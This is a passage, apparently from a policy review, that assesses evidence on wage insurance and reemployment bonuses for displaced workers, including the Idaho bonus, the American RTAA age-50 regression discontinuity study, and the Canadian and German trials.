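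None of these trials focused on displaced workers. A fourth, in New Jersey, covered people who had lost jobs after at least three years with one employer, but it required them to take part in job-search activities and told them about the bonus only after seven weeks on benefits. Levine and Lordeman left it out of their review partly for these reasons. In Washington, older workers with high earnings had some of the largest responses to the bonus. The evaluators suggested that people who had lost long-held jobs might have been discouraged and had more room to search harder.

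The Washington evaluators also found stronger responses in areas where unemployment was below 5 percent. They thought workers in areas with higher unemployment might not have expected to get more offers by searching harder. If automation displaced many people in one area at once, their situation would be closer to that of these workers.

The best bonus design shortened time on benefits by about a week, while wage insurance shortened simulated time out of work by six to eight weeks. Hyman and colleagues point out that the average wage insurance payment was about ten times as large as the bonuses. Displaced workers aged 50 and over also tend to be out of work for much longer than ordinary claimants, so their spells can be shortened by more.

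### Idaho's bonus in 2020

Idaho was the first state to offer a reemployment bonus widely outside an experiment. In June 2020, the Idaho governor's office announced payments of up to $1,500 (*Gov. Little to offer back-to-work cash bonuses*, 2020), arguing that more than 60 percent of Americans out of work because of the pandemic were receiving more in benefits than they had earned in wages. According to the law firm Ogletree, the state paid the full amount for jobs of at least 30 hours a week and $750 for jobs of at least 20 hours, until a $100 million fund ran out. Employers had to apply on their workers' behalf.

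Hobbs and Strain (2024), in *Do Reemployment Bonuses Increase Employment?*, compared Idaho with other states before and after the bonus began. According to the abstract of the 2026 journal version, the share of Idaho's population with a job rose by 3.6 percentage points relative to other states. The unemployment rate fell by 0.7 points, and the share of people neither working nor looking for work fell by 2.9 points.

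These effects look too large to come from the bonus alone. Idaho had about 1.4 million residents aged 16 and over, so 3.6 points is about 50,000 people. But $100 million would pay for only about 67,000 full-time bonuses. Unless many of the bonuses were for part-time jobs, about three in four recipients would have to be people who would not otherwise have worked. States also reopened at different speeds in 2020, and Idaho's recovery may have differed for reasons unrelated to the bonus. Strain and Hobbs advise caution about applying the results to the whole country.

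### What the model leaves out

In the model, people stop looking for work once they take a job. In practice, a displaced worker could take a $40,000 job, collect wage insurance and keep applying for jobs at $45,000. Because she could still move to a better-paid job, her reservation wage could fall further than the model implies. Hyman and colleagues note that people might also use the payment to enter a new industry or to take a job with low starting pay and faster raises, although they found no sign of either among the workers they studied.

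The worker in the model also has no savings, cannot borrow and does not mind risk. A real household running out of money may accept a poor job even without wage insurance, in which case the payment would support its income but do little to shorten the search. The simulation leaves out the benefit cap and the earnings limit. This is reasonable for RTAA's recipients, most of whom never reached the cap, but not for better-paid office workers.

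Hyman and colleagues' model represents skill loss only as a steady fall in wage offers. If new technology has made a worker's skills less valuable, her offers may be low from the first day, and returning to work sooner would not restore her old wage. In *Technological Change and Insuring Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2025) model changing technology and workers' choice of occupation. The best policy in their model combines retraining subsidies with more generous support for unemployed people than the United States now provides. Hyman and colleagues' model does not include training, so it can't show whether wage insurance would do more than retraining for workers whose skills have lost value.

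Finally, the model treats the wages on offer as fixed. Employers had little opportunity to respond to RTAA by offering less, because few job seekers were eligible and employers did not know which ones. A national programme could give them a reason to lower their offers. The worker's chance of an offer also depends only on her own effort, so the model can't show what happens when many displaced people search harder for the same few jobs.

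## The American programme: what happened at the age-50 cutoff

The search model implies that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner. This is hard to check for the American programme because, although Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington assigned their bonus offers at random, the federal government never did so with ATAA or RTAA payments. Economists have had to compare eligible workers with similar displaced workers who could not collect.

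The first attempt to study ATAA was part of an evaluation of TAA for the Department of Labor. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared TAA participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. For ATAA, they used propensity score matching, which estimates each person's chance of being in a programme from characteristics such as age and past earnings, then pairs participants with non-participants who had about the same chance. The evaluators had "serious doubts about the quality of the comparison group matches" for ATAA.

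Hyman and colleagues trace these doubts to the definition of the ATAA group, which depended partly on what happened to people after the layoff. Everyone who collected had gone back to work quickly, because ATAA had a 26-week deadline. Recipients would therefore seem to find work faster than similar claimants as a whole, some of whom were still looking, even if the payment had no effect. They would seem no faster than claimants who had also found a job within 26 weeks, even if the payment had a large effect. The 2012 evaluation therefore can't show whether wage insurance shortens unemployment.

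### The effect of eligibility

Any comparison of people who collect wage insurance with people who don't has a similar flaw. Only workers whose pay has fallen can collect, so the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the payment, as Hyman and colleagues point out in *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

They instead estimated the effect of eligibility, which is the average difference the offer of wage insurance makes to everyone who qualifies, including people who never collect. Suppose 100 displaced workers are eligible, 30 collect, and the offer raises the number in work from 40 to 50. The effect of eligibility is then 10 percentage points.

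The payment raised recipients' employment by 33 points only if all ten extra jobs went to the 30 recipients and the offer changed nothing for the other 70 workers. But a worker who searched harder because she expected a top-up might have found a job that paid more than her old one, and so never collected the payment. Of the workers under 50 who found new jobs, 32 percent earned too much to qualify, either because they earned more than before or because they earned more than the program's limit. Hyman and colleagues therefore did not try to estimate the effect of the payment on recipients alone.

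The effect of eligibility is also the more useful figure for a government deciding whether to offer wage insurance, because officials can offer it but can't make anyone take a lower-paid job.

### Comparing workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues based their comparison on RTAA's age rule. When the Department of Labor certified a petition, every worker in the layoff could get training and extended unemployment benefits, but only those aged 50 or over could also get wage insurance. If two machinists aged 48 and 51 lost their jobs in the same layoff, only the older one could collect it.

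A simple comparison of everyone over 50 with everyone under 50 would mix the effect of wage insurance with the effect of age, because older displaced workers find work less often and recover less of their pay. Hyman and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff. They fitted one straight line to the outcomes of workers under 50 and another to those of workers over 50, then measured the gap between the lines at exactly 50:

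outcome = a + b × O + c × (age − 50) + d × O × (age − 50)

O is 1 for workers who were 50 or over at the layoff and 0 for younger workers. The slope with age is c below the cutoff and c + d above it. These slopes account for gradual changes with age, and b is the jump at 50. Hyman and colleagues estimated b separately for each quarter, from two years before the layoff to four years after it.

The method works only if workers just over 50 and just under 50 are alike in every other way. That assumption would fail if workers could time their job loss to come after they turned 50, but the employer and the Department of Labor set the dates for a whole plant. The number of workers at each age also did not jump at 50.

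A worker who lost her job at 49 could still collect if she was 50 when she started the new one. Hyman and colleagues therefore left out workers who turned 50 between the layoff and the quarter they were studying. They limited this exclusion to six quarters because very few people younger than 48 and a half at the layoff ever collected. In estimates for two years after the layoff, they had to extend the line for younger workers across a gap of a year and a half to reach 50. If employment fell faster with age in that gap than the line implied, the estimated jump would be too small, and if it fell more slowly, too large.

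They checked this in two ways. First, they put the workers in the gap back in. The estimates shrank, as expected when part of the younger group can collect, but most stayed significant at the 10 percent level. Second, they used a method that assumes the effect builds up steadily with the share of time a worker is eligible, and the results were close to the main ones.

### Why disability insurance matters

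Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50 in the United States. Officials decide many claims using tables that treat older applicants as less able to move into a different kind of work. Someone who hopes to qualify has a reason not to take a job, so some displaced workers would stop looking for work at 50 even without wage insurance. This would hide part of any positive effect of the insurance.

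Food stamps pose a similar problem because their work requirements for childless adults end at 50. But the government had suspended those requirements for about 95 percent of the study period, so Hyman and colleagues could disregard them.

To separate wage insurance from the disability rules, they used a second group of workers, whose petitions for TAA the Department of Labor had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules at 50 but could not get wage insurance at any age. Any jump among them should come from the disability rules or something else that affects everyone at 50. Subtracting it from the jump among certified workers should leave the effect of wage insurance:

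effect of eligibility = jump among certified workers − jump among denied workers

Workers whose petitions were denied are a plausible comparison group because certification depended partly on chance. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators at random, and Hyman's earlier research found that some investigators were more lenient than others. Many denied petitions closely resembled certified ones.

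### The workers in the study

Hyman and colleagues obtained the petitions through freedom of information requests and matched them to Census Bureau payroll records from 24 states and the District of Columbia, which give each worker's date of birth, employer and quarterly earnings. They kept people aged 22 to 60 who had steady earnings in the second year before the layoff, had petitions dated May 2009 or later, and had lost their jobs by the end of 2013. They also required at least one full quarter out of work, to exclude people who had moved directly to another employer. This left 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms, 28,000 with certified petitions and 48,500 with denied ones.

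| | Certified workers | Denied workers | All displaced workers (national survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at layoff | 45 | 43 | 40 |
| No education beyond high school | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| College degree | 17% | 22% | 28% |
| Years with last employer | 7.2 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Earlier yearly earnings | $45,160 | $48,620 | $40,927 |

Denied workers were slightly younger and better paid than certified ones, had more schooling and came from much larger firms. The method compares the two groups' jumps at 50 rather than their overall levels, so these differences do not by themselves bias the comparison. They would if they made one group respond more strongly to the disability rules. In the combined comparison, Hyman and colleagues tested 22 characteristics from before the layoff and found a significant difference at 50 in only one, about what chance would produce.

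### What changed at 50

Two years after the layoff, certified workers just over 50 were more likely to have a job than those just under 50. Among denied workers, the older group was less likely to have one. Earnings followed the same pattern. Hyman and colleagues measured earnings as a share of each worker's previous pay, counting people without a job as earning nothing and excluding wage insurance payments.

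| Jump at age 50, two years after the layoff | Certified workers | Denied workers | Effect of eligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in work | +8.8 points | −7.7 points | 16.5 points |
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 points | −7.1 points | 14.1 points |

Certified workers just under 50 were earning a little over 40 percent of their old pay at that time, so a 14-point gain is large.

Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 points during the first two years. The effect then faded, and by the end of the fourth year it was small and statistically insignificant. Earnings stayed about 10 points higher for much of the period, and the gain was still statistically significant after four years.

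Eligibility shortened the first spell out of work by about one quarter. Counting later spells as well, eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over the four years (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). Most of the gain came early, because eligible workers were much more likely to return to work after a single quarter. A worker who learned about the programme six months after the layoff would have missed the period when it helped most.

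Wage insurance did not measurably change whether people ever went back to work. About 80 percent of ineligible workers found a job at some point in the four years, and eligibility raised that share by an estimated 0.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 6. The programme brought forward the return of people who would have found work anyway. If automation left many people unable to find any job, this result gives no reason to expect wage insurance to help them.

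Over the four years, ineligible workers earned $68,630 in total, less than a year and a half of their old pay. Eligible workers earned $18,260 more, a gain of 27 percent before counting any payments from the programme. A rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from extra time in work. The new jobs of ineligible workers paid about $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter, so 1.26 extra quarters of work would be worth $10,000 to $12,600. Hyman and colleagues attribute 65.5 percent of the gain, or about $12,000, to the higher chance of being in work.

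The remaining $6,300 came from higher earnings among people who had jobs, mostly in the fourth year. This gain is harder to explain, because eligible workers did not start their new jobs on significantly higher pay. The study also has the fewest people in that year, because its payroll records end in 2014.

### How much depends on the denied workers

About half of the estimated effect at two years comes from a fall in employment and earnings among denied workers, and the rest from a rise among certified workers. The split is similar for total earnings. On a chart of Hyman and colleagues' results, certified workers gain about $10,000 at the age cutoff by the end of the period, and denied workers lose about $14,000. The gap of about $24,000 is larger than the $18,260 estimate, probably because the researchers chose the range of ages separately for each calculation.

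Without the denied workers as a comparison group, the estimated employment gain at two years is 8.8 percentage points instead of 16.5, and the estimated four-year earnings gain is about $10,000 instead of $18,260. These smaller gains are still substantial. The estimates for time out of work are similar with or without the denied workers. If looser disability rules reduce employment at all, the estimates from certified workers alone are too low, so they are a reasonable lower figure for a cautious reader.

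A fall of 7.7 points means that about one in thirteen denied workers was out of work two years after the layoff because they were just over 50 rather than just under, which is a lot to attribute to a change in the disability rules. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that the fall is relatively large, and cite earlier research in which workers displaced by trade were particularly likely to receive disability insurance. Their payroll records do not include disability benefits, so they could not check whether claims rose at 50.

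The comparison could make the estimated effect of wage insurance too low or too high. Certified firms shrank more than denied ones, so certified workers may have had worse job prospects. If so, disability benefits would have attracted more of them at 50, and the estimate would be too low. But certified workers also had up to three years of training and extended unemployment benefits, and may have been less inclined to apply for disability insurance while that support lasted. In that case, the denied workers' fall would overstate the fall certified workers would have had without wage insurance, and the estimate would be too high.

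The disability rules loosen again at 55, which let Hyman and colleagues test whether certified workers responded to those rules much as denied workers did. Certified workers could get wage insurance on both sides of 55, so becoming eligible for it cannot explain any change at that age. Their employment and earnings fell significantly at 55, by about as much as denied workers' had fallen at 50. This counts against the idea that TAA's longer benefits kept certified workers from turning to disability insurance.

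Hyman and colleagues subtracted the change at age 55 among denied workers from the change among certified workers. The difference was negative in every quarter after the layoff, though usually not significantly different from zero. If certified workers also reacted a little more strongly than denied workers at 50, the main estimate would be too low. The test is still indirect, because disability rules are looser from 55 than from 50, and the rules at the two ages may attract different people.

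Another analysis tried to avoid relying on the similarity of the two groups by using the random assignment of investigators. Whether a worker's petition was certified sometimes depended on whether a lenient or a strict investigator handled it. This approach gave larger effects than the main one, but the estimates were too imprecise to be significantly different from zero. Investigators certified most petitions in this period, so there was too little variation in the outcomes.

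### Firms where workers were likely to collect

The main results cover only the certified petitions predicted to have high take-up of wage insurance, about half of the total. Many eligible workers did not know about wage insurance, so Hyman and colleagues predicted take-up with a machine learning model trained on records of who had collected payments between 2009 and 2011.

Limiting the sample to petitions with high predicted take-up changes which workers the estimate covers, but it does not undermine the comparison at 50, because the younger and older workers came from the same petitions. When Hyman and colleagues varied the cut-off for predicted take-up, the four-year earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, with a preferred estimate of $18,260. The gain generally grew as they narrowed the sample to petitions with higher predicted take-up. When they included all petitions, the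 reduction in time out of work was only slightly smaller.

The apparent benefit was larger where more workers were likely to collect wage insurance, and a poorly chosen comparison group alone would give no obvious reason for that. But for a new programme as little known to workers as RTAA was, a figure towards the bottom of the range would be a safer guide. The researchers could also apply the selection only to approved petitions, because they had no records from which to predict take-up among denied ones.

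Other checks made little difference. Hyman and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines, gave more weight to workers close to 50, and narrowed and widened the range of ages. With the narrowest range, the results were less precise but still marginally significant. They also added workers who had moved to a new employer without a full quarter out of work, and drew denied petitions from as far back as 2002. Census confidentiality rules limit what they can publish, so they report several of these checks only in words, and readers can't see how far the estimates moved. The study was last revised in June 2024, and EconPapers' *Details about Adam Leive*, a list of one co-author's research, still had it as a working paper in October 2025.

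### Whether training explains part of the effect

Even if the comparison at 50 is sound, it measures the effect of offering wage insurance to workers who already had TAA's other benefits. Workers under 50 had to be in training to keep their extended unemployment benefits, and people in training are less likely to have a job. Workers over 50 could claim wage insurance without training. Part of the employment gain in the first two years could therefore come from older workers skipping training that would have delayed their return to work.

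The employment gain among certified workers disappeared after three years, by which time both wage insurance and training had ended, so the timing fits either the effect of the payment or the effect of workers skipping training. A worker displaced by automation would not qualify for TAA and so would have no TAA training to skip. If skipped training accounts for much of the gain, wage insurance would speed up her return to work by less than it did for RTAA's workers.

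Training may explain part of the estimated reduction in time out of work. Hyman and colleagues argue that training is not essential to their results, because their search model can reproduce them without it, but the model accounted for only about half of that reduction. The four-year earnings gain is stronger evidence for wage insurance, because it remained after the courses had ended and the younger workers had had time to use what they had learned.

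### The smaller effects in Virginia

Hyman and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern in their earlier study of Virginia. They compared 1,003 workers who were 50 to 54 when they were laid off with 1,027 who were 45 to 49. About 30 percent of the older group collected wage insurance, and 5 percent of the younger group did, because some of them had turned 50 in time to qualify. Virginia was not one of the 24 states in the national study, so the two studies cover different workers.

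After the layoffs, employment in both groups fell by about 60 percent and average earnings by nearly 80 percent before they began to recover. The older group was more likely to be in work for the next three years, but after that its employment rate was the same as the younger group's or slightly lower. The older workers' earnings were a little higher at first, because more of them had jobs, but later fell consistently below the younger workers'. The national study, by contrast, still showed a clear earnings gain at the end of the fourth year.

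In 2021, Hyman and colleagues took the similar long-run results as a sign that wage insurance and TAA training might work about equally well. Most of the younger workers had taken training, which Hyman's earlier research had found to raise earnings substantially, so on this interpretation the older workers did well to keep up. The interpretation also supports the suspicion that the older workers led early on partly because younger workers were in training.

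In the 2024 paper, Hyman and colleagues argue instead that the Virginia method was biased against wage insurance. Employment and earnings after a layoff decline with age, and the older group was on average about four and a half years older. When the two groups are compared without adjusting for age, this decline counts against any gain from wage insurance. The national study adjusted for the decline and measured the jump at 50. The looser disability rules would also have held back the older group, as Hyman and colleagues had noted in 2021.

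The Virginia regressions adjusted for age, but this probably did not solve the problem. They used a single age curve for the periods before and after the layoff. Nearly everyone in the sample was working before the layoff, whatever their age, so the curve would have understated how much age mattered afterwards.

The Virginia records left out people who had used no federal job programme, so they would have missed some workers who found good jobs quickly. However, the two groups had similar earnings before the layoff, and there was no gap in the number of workers at age 50. The Virginia study supports the finding that eligible workers returned to work sooner, but not an effect as large as the national estimate. Because of the age difference, it is also a poor test of whether earnings stayed higher in the long run.

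### How far the estimate applies to other workers

A regression discontinuity estimates the effect at the cutoff, so the study can show how people displaced at about 50 responded, but not how much younger or older workers would. A 35-year-old has more working years ahead, so two years of payments matter less to her than the wage she will earn afterwards, and she may be less willing to take a low offer. A 62-year-old may be choosing between a poor job and retirement.

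Only people who had lost their jobs by the end of 2010 could have four full years of records, so the $18,260 figure is based on workers who began looking for work during or just after the worst American recession in decades. Ineligible workers took almost a year and a half on average to find a new job. In a stronger labour market they would have found one sooner, leaving less unemployment for wage insurance to shorten.

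Hyman and colleagues tested whether their result depended on bad local conditions and found no significant difference between counties with above-median and below-median unemployment. That is mildly reassuring for a programme in ordinary times, but all the counties were in the same national slump. The comparison provides little evidence about a boom, or about a shock in which the jobs displaced workers usually fall back on are also disappearing.

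The study also found no significant differences by sex, race or education. The result for education matters most for AI, since the office workers it might displace are more likely to have degrees than the workers in this study. Only 17 percent of certified workers had a college degree, and fewer still were graduates close to 50, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between graduates and others.

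No one in the study qualified for wage insurance because of automation alone. Some certified plants had probably introduced new machinery while losing sales to imports, and since 2009 TAA had also covered service firms as well as the suppliers and customers of firms hit by trade. Workers who had lost their jobs mainly to technology would more often have been in the denied group, which could not receive wage insurance, so the study provides little evidence of how they would have responded to the offer.

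## The Canadian and German trials

In the mid-1990s Canada ran the only trial that randomly chose which displaced workers were offered wage insurance. Workers could qualify whatever the cause of their layoff, so the Canadian results apply more directly than the American ones to people who lose jobs to automation. Germany later gave unemployed people aged 50 and over a legal right to wage insurance. Economists could not withhold the payment, so they randomised who received a brochure about it.

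### Canada's Earnings Supplement Project

The Social Research and Demonstration Corporation, a Canadian research organisation, ran the trial for the federal government. The full evaluation appeared in 1999, and *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reported the results in a journal. *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010), a review by the corporation's president for a government meeting on displaced workers, describes the trial's rules, its main results and the likely reasons for them.

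The offer went to people on unemployment insurance who had permanently lost a job they had held for at least three years. The supplement covered 75 percent of the gap between old and new pay, up to C$250 a week. A worker reached that maximum with a pay cut of about C$17,300 a year. Old pay above the ceiling on insured earnings did not count. The new job had to provide at least 30 hours a week and could not be with the old employer at the same location.

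Workers had 26 weeks from the day of the offer to find the job. The two years of payments also ran from that day, so each week of searching used up a week of the supplement. Someone whose pay fell from $30,000 to $24,000 would collect about $8,100 in all if she started work after ten weeks, $6,750 if she started after 26 weeks, and nothing if she started a week later. RTAA would have paid her $6,000 for a job found at any time in the first 26 weeks, so the Canadian offer was larger and gave her a stronger reason to find work quickly.

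The researchers enrolled 8,144 people over twelve months in Granby, Toronto, Oshawa, Winnipeg and Saskatoon, and randomly assigned half of them to the supplement. Nearly everyone eligible agreed to take part. According to Statistics Canada, 89 percent of participants answered a telephone survey 15 months after they enrolled.

About 60 of every 100 people offered the supplement did not find a full-time job in time. About 30 found one that paid less than their old job, and the other ten or so presumably matched or beat their old pay. Of the 30 who qualified, 21 collected the supplement. Recipients collected an average of $8,705 for 64 weeks of work, or about $136 a week, which corresponds to a pay cut of roughly $9,400 a year. When the two years ended, 44 percent of recipients were still collecting, so their pay was still below its old level.

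The offer raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. Allowing for chance, with about 4,000 people in each group, the true effect was probably between 2 and 7 points. The offer led about 180 more people to find full-time work, while about 850 collected the supplement. Even if all 180 collected it, nearly four in five recipients would have found a full-time job within six months without the offer, though perhaps a different one.

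Fifteen months after the offer, average earnings in the supplement group were 4.6 percent lower than in the control group. Voyer suggests that the supplement led a few people to take lower-paid jobs than they otherwise would have.

Average time on unemployment benefits differed by 0.2 weeks, or 0.9 percent, between the groups. Such a small difference is compatible with the gain in employment, because if 4.4 percent of people left the benefit rolls five weeks sooner, the average would fall by only 0.2 weeks.

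Because benefits did not fall, the government recovered little of what it spent. In the first 15 months, the trial cost the government $1,340 per person offered the supplement, before counting extra income tax. People in this group were $569 better off on average. The remaining $770 or so replaced wages they would have earned without the offer.

### Why the Canadian effect was small

In the follow-up survey, Bloom and colleagues found that the main barrier to using the supplement was "an inability to find suitable new full-time work in time" (quoted in Hyman and colleagues). Voyer gives the same explanation. A supplement does not create jobs, so it can do little where even low-paid jobs are scarce. Voyer says the Canadian economy was doing well in 1995 and 1996, but also that unemployment was close to its level in early 2010, soon after a recession.

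The researchers also held focus groups about halfway through the 26 weeks. By then most participants had concluded that the job market was tough and that they would have to consider different, lower-paid work. They said the supplement had widened their search to include entry-level jobs in their own field or in others, but had not made them search harder or start sooner. Almost all of them ruled out moving to another town.

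This fits only half of the search model, in which wage insurance lowers the reservation wage and raises search effort. People who already felt strong financial pressure to find work and missed the sense of identity a job had given them may have had little room to search harder. Focus groups are weak evidence on this, since people may not know how hard they would have searched without the offer.

Voyer concludes that a government should not expect such a programme to get people back to work much sooner or to save much on benefits. The supplement did better as compensation, giving a small group of people with large losses a substantial temporary income and easing much of their anxiety.

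Voyer also discusses ways a government might get a larger effect, such as making the offer conditional on accepting help with the job search. People who have spent years with one employer have seldom looked for work recently. If the help worked well, it might matter more than the supplement, and it would probably cost much less.

Changing the timing is harder. An early offer pays many people who would soon have found work anyway, and if it is generous, it might also lead some people to claim unemployment insurance who otherwise would not. If the government waits to see who struggles to find work, it pays benefits for longer, and employers may no longer want those people by the time it makes the offer.

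### Germany's wage insurance, 2003 to 2011

Germany introduced its programme, Entgeltsicherung, in January 2003 as part of the Hartz reforms to unemployment benefits and job placement. The first version paid half the loss in take-home pay for as long as the worker's unemployment benefit would have lasted. It also topped up pension contributions to 90 percent of their earlier level. To qualify, a worker had to lose at least €50 a month and have at least 180 days of benefit left. A later version paid for two years, at 50 percent and then 30 percent. Bernhard, Brussig and colleagues (2007) report in *Entgeltsicherung* that the more generous rules in force from 2007 fixed some of the faults that an official evaluation had found.

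The formula used take-home pay, so the payment was smaller than the subsidy rate suggests. Van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, give the example of a single worker whose monthly pay falls from €4,000 to €3,500 before tax. After taxes and contributions, the loss is €223, so the programme paid €111 a month in the first year and would have paid about €67 in the second. The formula also did not compensate for lost hours. If someone went from 40 hours a week to 30, it counted only three-quarters of the old pay.

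Few people used the programme at first. Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues (2006), in *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“*, counted about 4,700 subsidised jobs begun in 2003 and 6,400 in 2004, respectively 0.7 percent and 1 percent of all jobs covered by social insurance that people aged 50 to 64 started in those years. The median payment in 2004 was €232 a month in western Germany and €194 in the east.

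To test whether the programme helped people back to work, Brussig and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how employment changed between 2002 and 2003 in two age groups. They looked at people who became unemployed in March 2002, before the programme existed, and in March 2003, after it had begun, and checked who had a job on November 1 of the same year. People aged 50 and 51 could claim in the second year, while people aged 48 and 49 could not claim in either. If the programme worked, the older group's chances of having a job should have improved relative to the younger group's. As the labour market worsened, both groups' chances fell by about the same amount, and the estimated effect was close to zero. The study excluded people aged 52 and over because a law that took effect in the same month as the programme made it easier to hire them on fixed-term contracts.

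The method could hardly have detected an effect. Even if the programme had created every job it subsidised in 2003, it would have raised hiring in the eligible age group by only 0.7 percent. If 40 percent of unemployed people would otherwise have found work by November, an increase of that size would raise the share to 40.3 percent.

Ammermüller, Boockmann and colleagues, in *Eingliederungszuschüsse und Entgeltsicherung für Ältere*, also found no significant effect of wage insurance, but found that subsidies to employers who hired older workers created additional jobs. Thomas Zwick, a co-author of both papers, wrote a third in 2006, which Hyman and colleagues include among the German studies that found minimal effects. The three papers came from closely related work on the same reforms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

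Interviews at ten employment agencies revealed practical obstacles. People typically found a job on their own and only then asked about the payment, although the official brochure told them to apply before starting work. Some agencies paid late applicants to avoid hardship, while others refused, arguing that anyone who had taken the job without the subsidy did not need it. Agencies could also turn down workers whose new employer paid less than the industry's collective agreement, even if the firm was not bound by it. That rule affected eastern Germany most, because fewer firms there follow collective agreements.

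### A trial of information

By 2011 the programme had grown to almost 20,000 participants, but it was still small, which earlier researchers had attributed to a lack of information. To test this, van den Berg and colleagues mailed a brochure about the programme to 2,600 unemployed men around October 1, 2011. They used employment records to identify about 23,000 unemployed men aged 50 to 64 who had worked steadily from 2005 to 2009 and had not been on low pay. They then chose the recipients at random within groups defined by age, region and whether the old employer had shed many workers. The rest served as the comparison group. The programme closed to new entrants at the end of that year, so the men had three months to find a job and claim.

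A telephone survey the following August showed that the brochure raised awareness of the programme by about 20 percentage points. Among men aged 50 to 54, for example, 82 percent of those who received the brochure knew of the programme, compared with 61 percent of the others. Employment records then showed who had claimed and who had found work.

| Effect of the brochure | Aged 50–54 | Aged 55–59 | Aged 60–64 |
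|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the programme | +21 points | +19 points | +18 points |
| Collected wage insurance | +2 points | +3 points | 0 |
| Found a job by the end of 2011 | −5 points | +2 points | 0 |
| Found a job by the end of 2012 | +1 point | +4 points | −1 point |
| Total earnings by the end of 2012 | −€1,593 | +€739 | −€109 |

Take-up rose by about 40 percent for the youngest group and 150 percent for men aged 55 to 59. Among men aged 50 to 54, the brochure did not raise employment, and it lowered earnings. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that the extra payments to this group were pure windfall and that the men may have become choosier about jobs. They see a real gain for men aged 55 to 59.

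There is some reason to doubt that gain. Half of it appeared in 2012, after the programme had closed to new entrants, so the payment itself cannot have caused that part. The brochure might have encouraged the men to keep looking for work, but in the survey those who received it were no more likely to report searching more actively. The gain was also the only significantly positive result among twelve estimates for employment and earnings, two of which were significantly negative.

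The brochure made only about one man in five aware of the programme, because most of the others had already heard of it or remained unaware of it. The comparison therefore captures only about a fifth of any effect of knowing about wage insurance. If learning of the programme raised employment by 8.8 points, the lower of the two American estimates at two years, the brochure would have raised it by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error for both of the younger age groups.

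van den Berg and colleagues also reversed this calculation to estimate the effect of awareness itself. For men aged 55 to 59, learning of the programme raised take-up by 14 points. It raised the chance of finding a job by the end of 2012 by 14 points as well, but with a standard error of 11, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 36. The German trial is compatible with no effect on employment and with an effect as large as the American one.

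In all three age groups, men who got the brochure were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to say that the programme made them willing to take lower-paid work, although the difference was statistically significant only for men over 60. They did not report searching more actively in any age group. Canadian workers had said much the same in focus groups.

### Why the American effect was larger

| | Canada, 1995–96 | Germany, 2003 | Germany, 2011 | United States, 2009–13 |
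|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the groups | Random offer of the payment | Age and year of job loss | Random brochure | Age at layoff |
| Subsidy rate | 75% | 50% | 50%, then 30% | 50% |
| Share who collected | 21% of those offered it | 0.7% of new hires aged 50–64 | 7% of men aged 50–54 sent the brochure, 5% of those aged 55–59 | About 30% in the Virginia study |
| Effect on employment | +4.4 points | None found | Uncertain | +8 to 17 points |

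Hyman and colleagues attribute the weaker foreign results mainly to barriers that RTAA did not have. They cite Canada's 26-week deadline, Germany's requirement to apply before starting work, low take-up and small samples. The published figures allow a partial test of each explanation.

Most of the German trial's findings are uncertain because its samples were small. Sample size doesn't explain the Canadian result, because that trial was large enough to rule out a gain of 8 points or more in the share of people who found full-time work within six months. Lack of awareness doesn't explain it either, because the Canadian researchers told everyone in the supplement group about the offer, whereas many eligible Americans had never heard of RTAA. Nor does the subsidy rate, which was higher in Canada than under RTAA.

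The deadline can explain only part of the gap. It reduced the number of people paid, because six in ten missed it. But the 4.4-point gain covers the 26 weeks when the offer was still open to everyone, and a deadline should have made people hurry during that time, as it seems to have done in the Pennsylvania bonus trial. Most of the American gain also came before a 26-week deadline would have passed. Such a deadline might have discouraged people who expected a long search from trying at all, but the Canadian trial has no separate results for them.

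Germany's rule on prior approval mattered less in the 2011 trial than interviews from the programme's early years suggest. Among men aged 50 to 54 who received the brochure, 18 percent had found a job by the end of 2011 and 7 percent had collected wage insurance. Among men aged 55 to 59, the figures were 11 and 5 percent. Roughly two in five of those who found work collected, and some of the others must have had new jobs that paid as much as their old ones. In Canada, about half of those who found a full-time job before the deadline collected. Take-up was low in both trials mainly because few people found work in time, so it was as much a result of the difficulty of finding jobs as a cause of the weak effect.

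The brochure also reached many men late. More than half had already been unemployed for over six months, past the stage when the American programme made the most difference.

Labour markets are harder to compare. Older unemployed Germans rarely find work even in good times. In April 2015, 4 percent of unemployed people aged 55 and over left unemployment each month, against 9 percent of those aged 25 to 54. The American programme produced large gains even around a deep recession, which counts against the idea that a weak labour market alone held back the Canadian supplement. But the three countries also differ in benefits, retirement rules and hiring, and one programme in each is too few to separate the effects of these differences.

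The comparison groups also differed. Canada's control group received ordinary unemployment insurance, as workers displaced by automation would, so it is the closer match for them. The American estimate may be too high because of TAA's training rules, the use of denied petitions and the focus on firms with high expected take-up. The Canadian results have none of these problems, but they can't be used to measure how much too high the American estimate might be.

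### How much weight the foreign evidence can bear

Cahuc (2018) surveyed wage insurance and two other policies that pay people who are partly in work, part-time unemployment insurance and short-time work, in *Wage Insurance, Part-Time Unemployment Insurance and Short-Time Work in the XXI Century*. Short-time work compensates employees whose hours an employer has cut to avoid layoffs. Cahuc sees a place for all three policies but warns that they are hard to design well. Adverse selection is one problem. Another is that insurance gives people less reason to avoid or shorten a loss, so a government should replace only part of the lost income.

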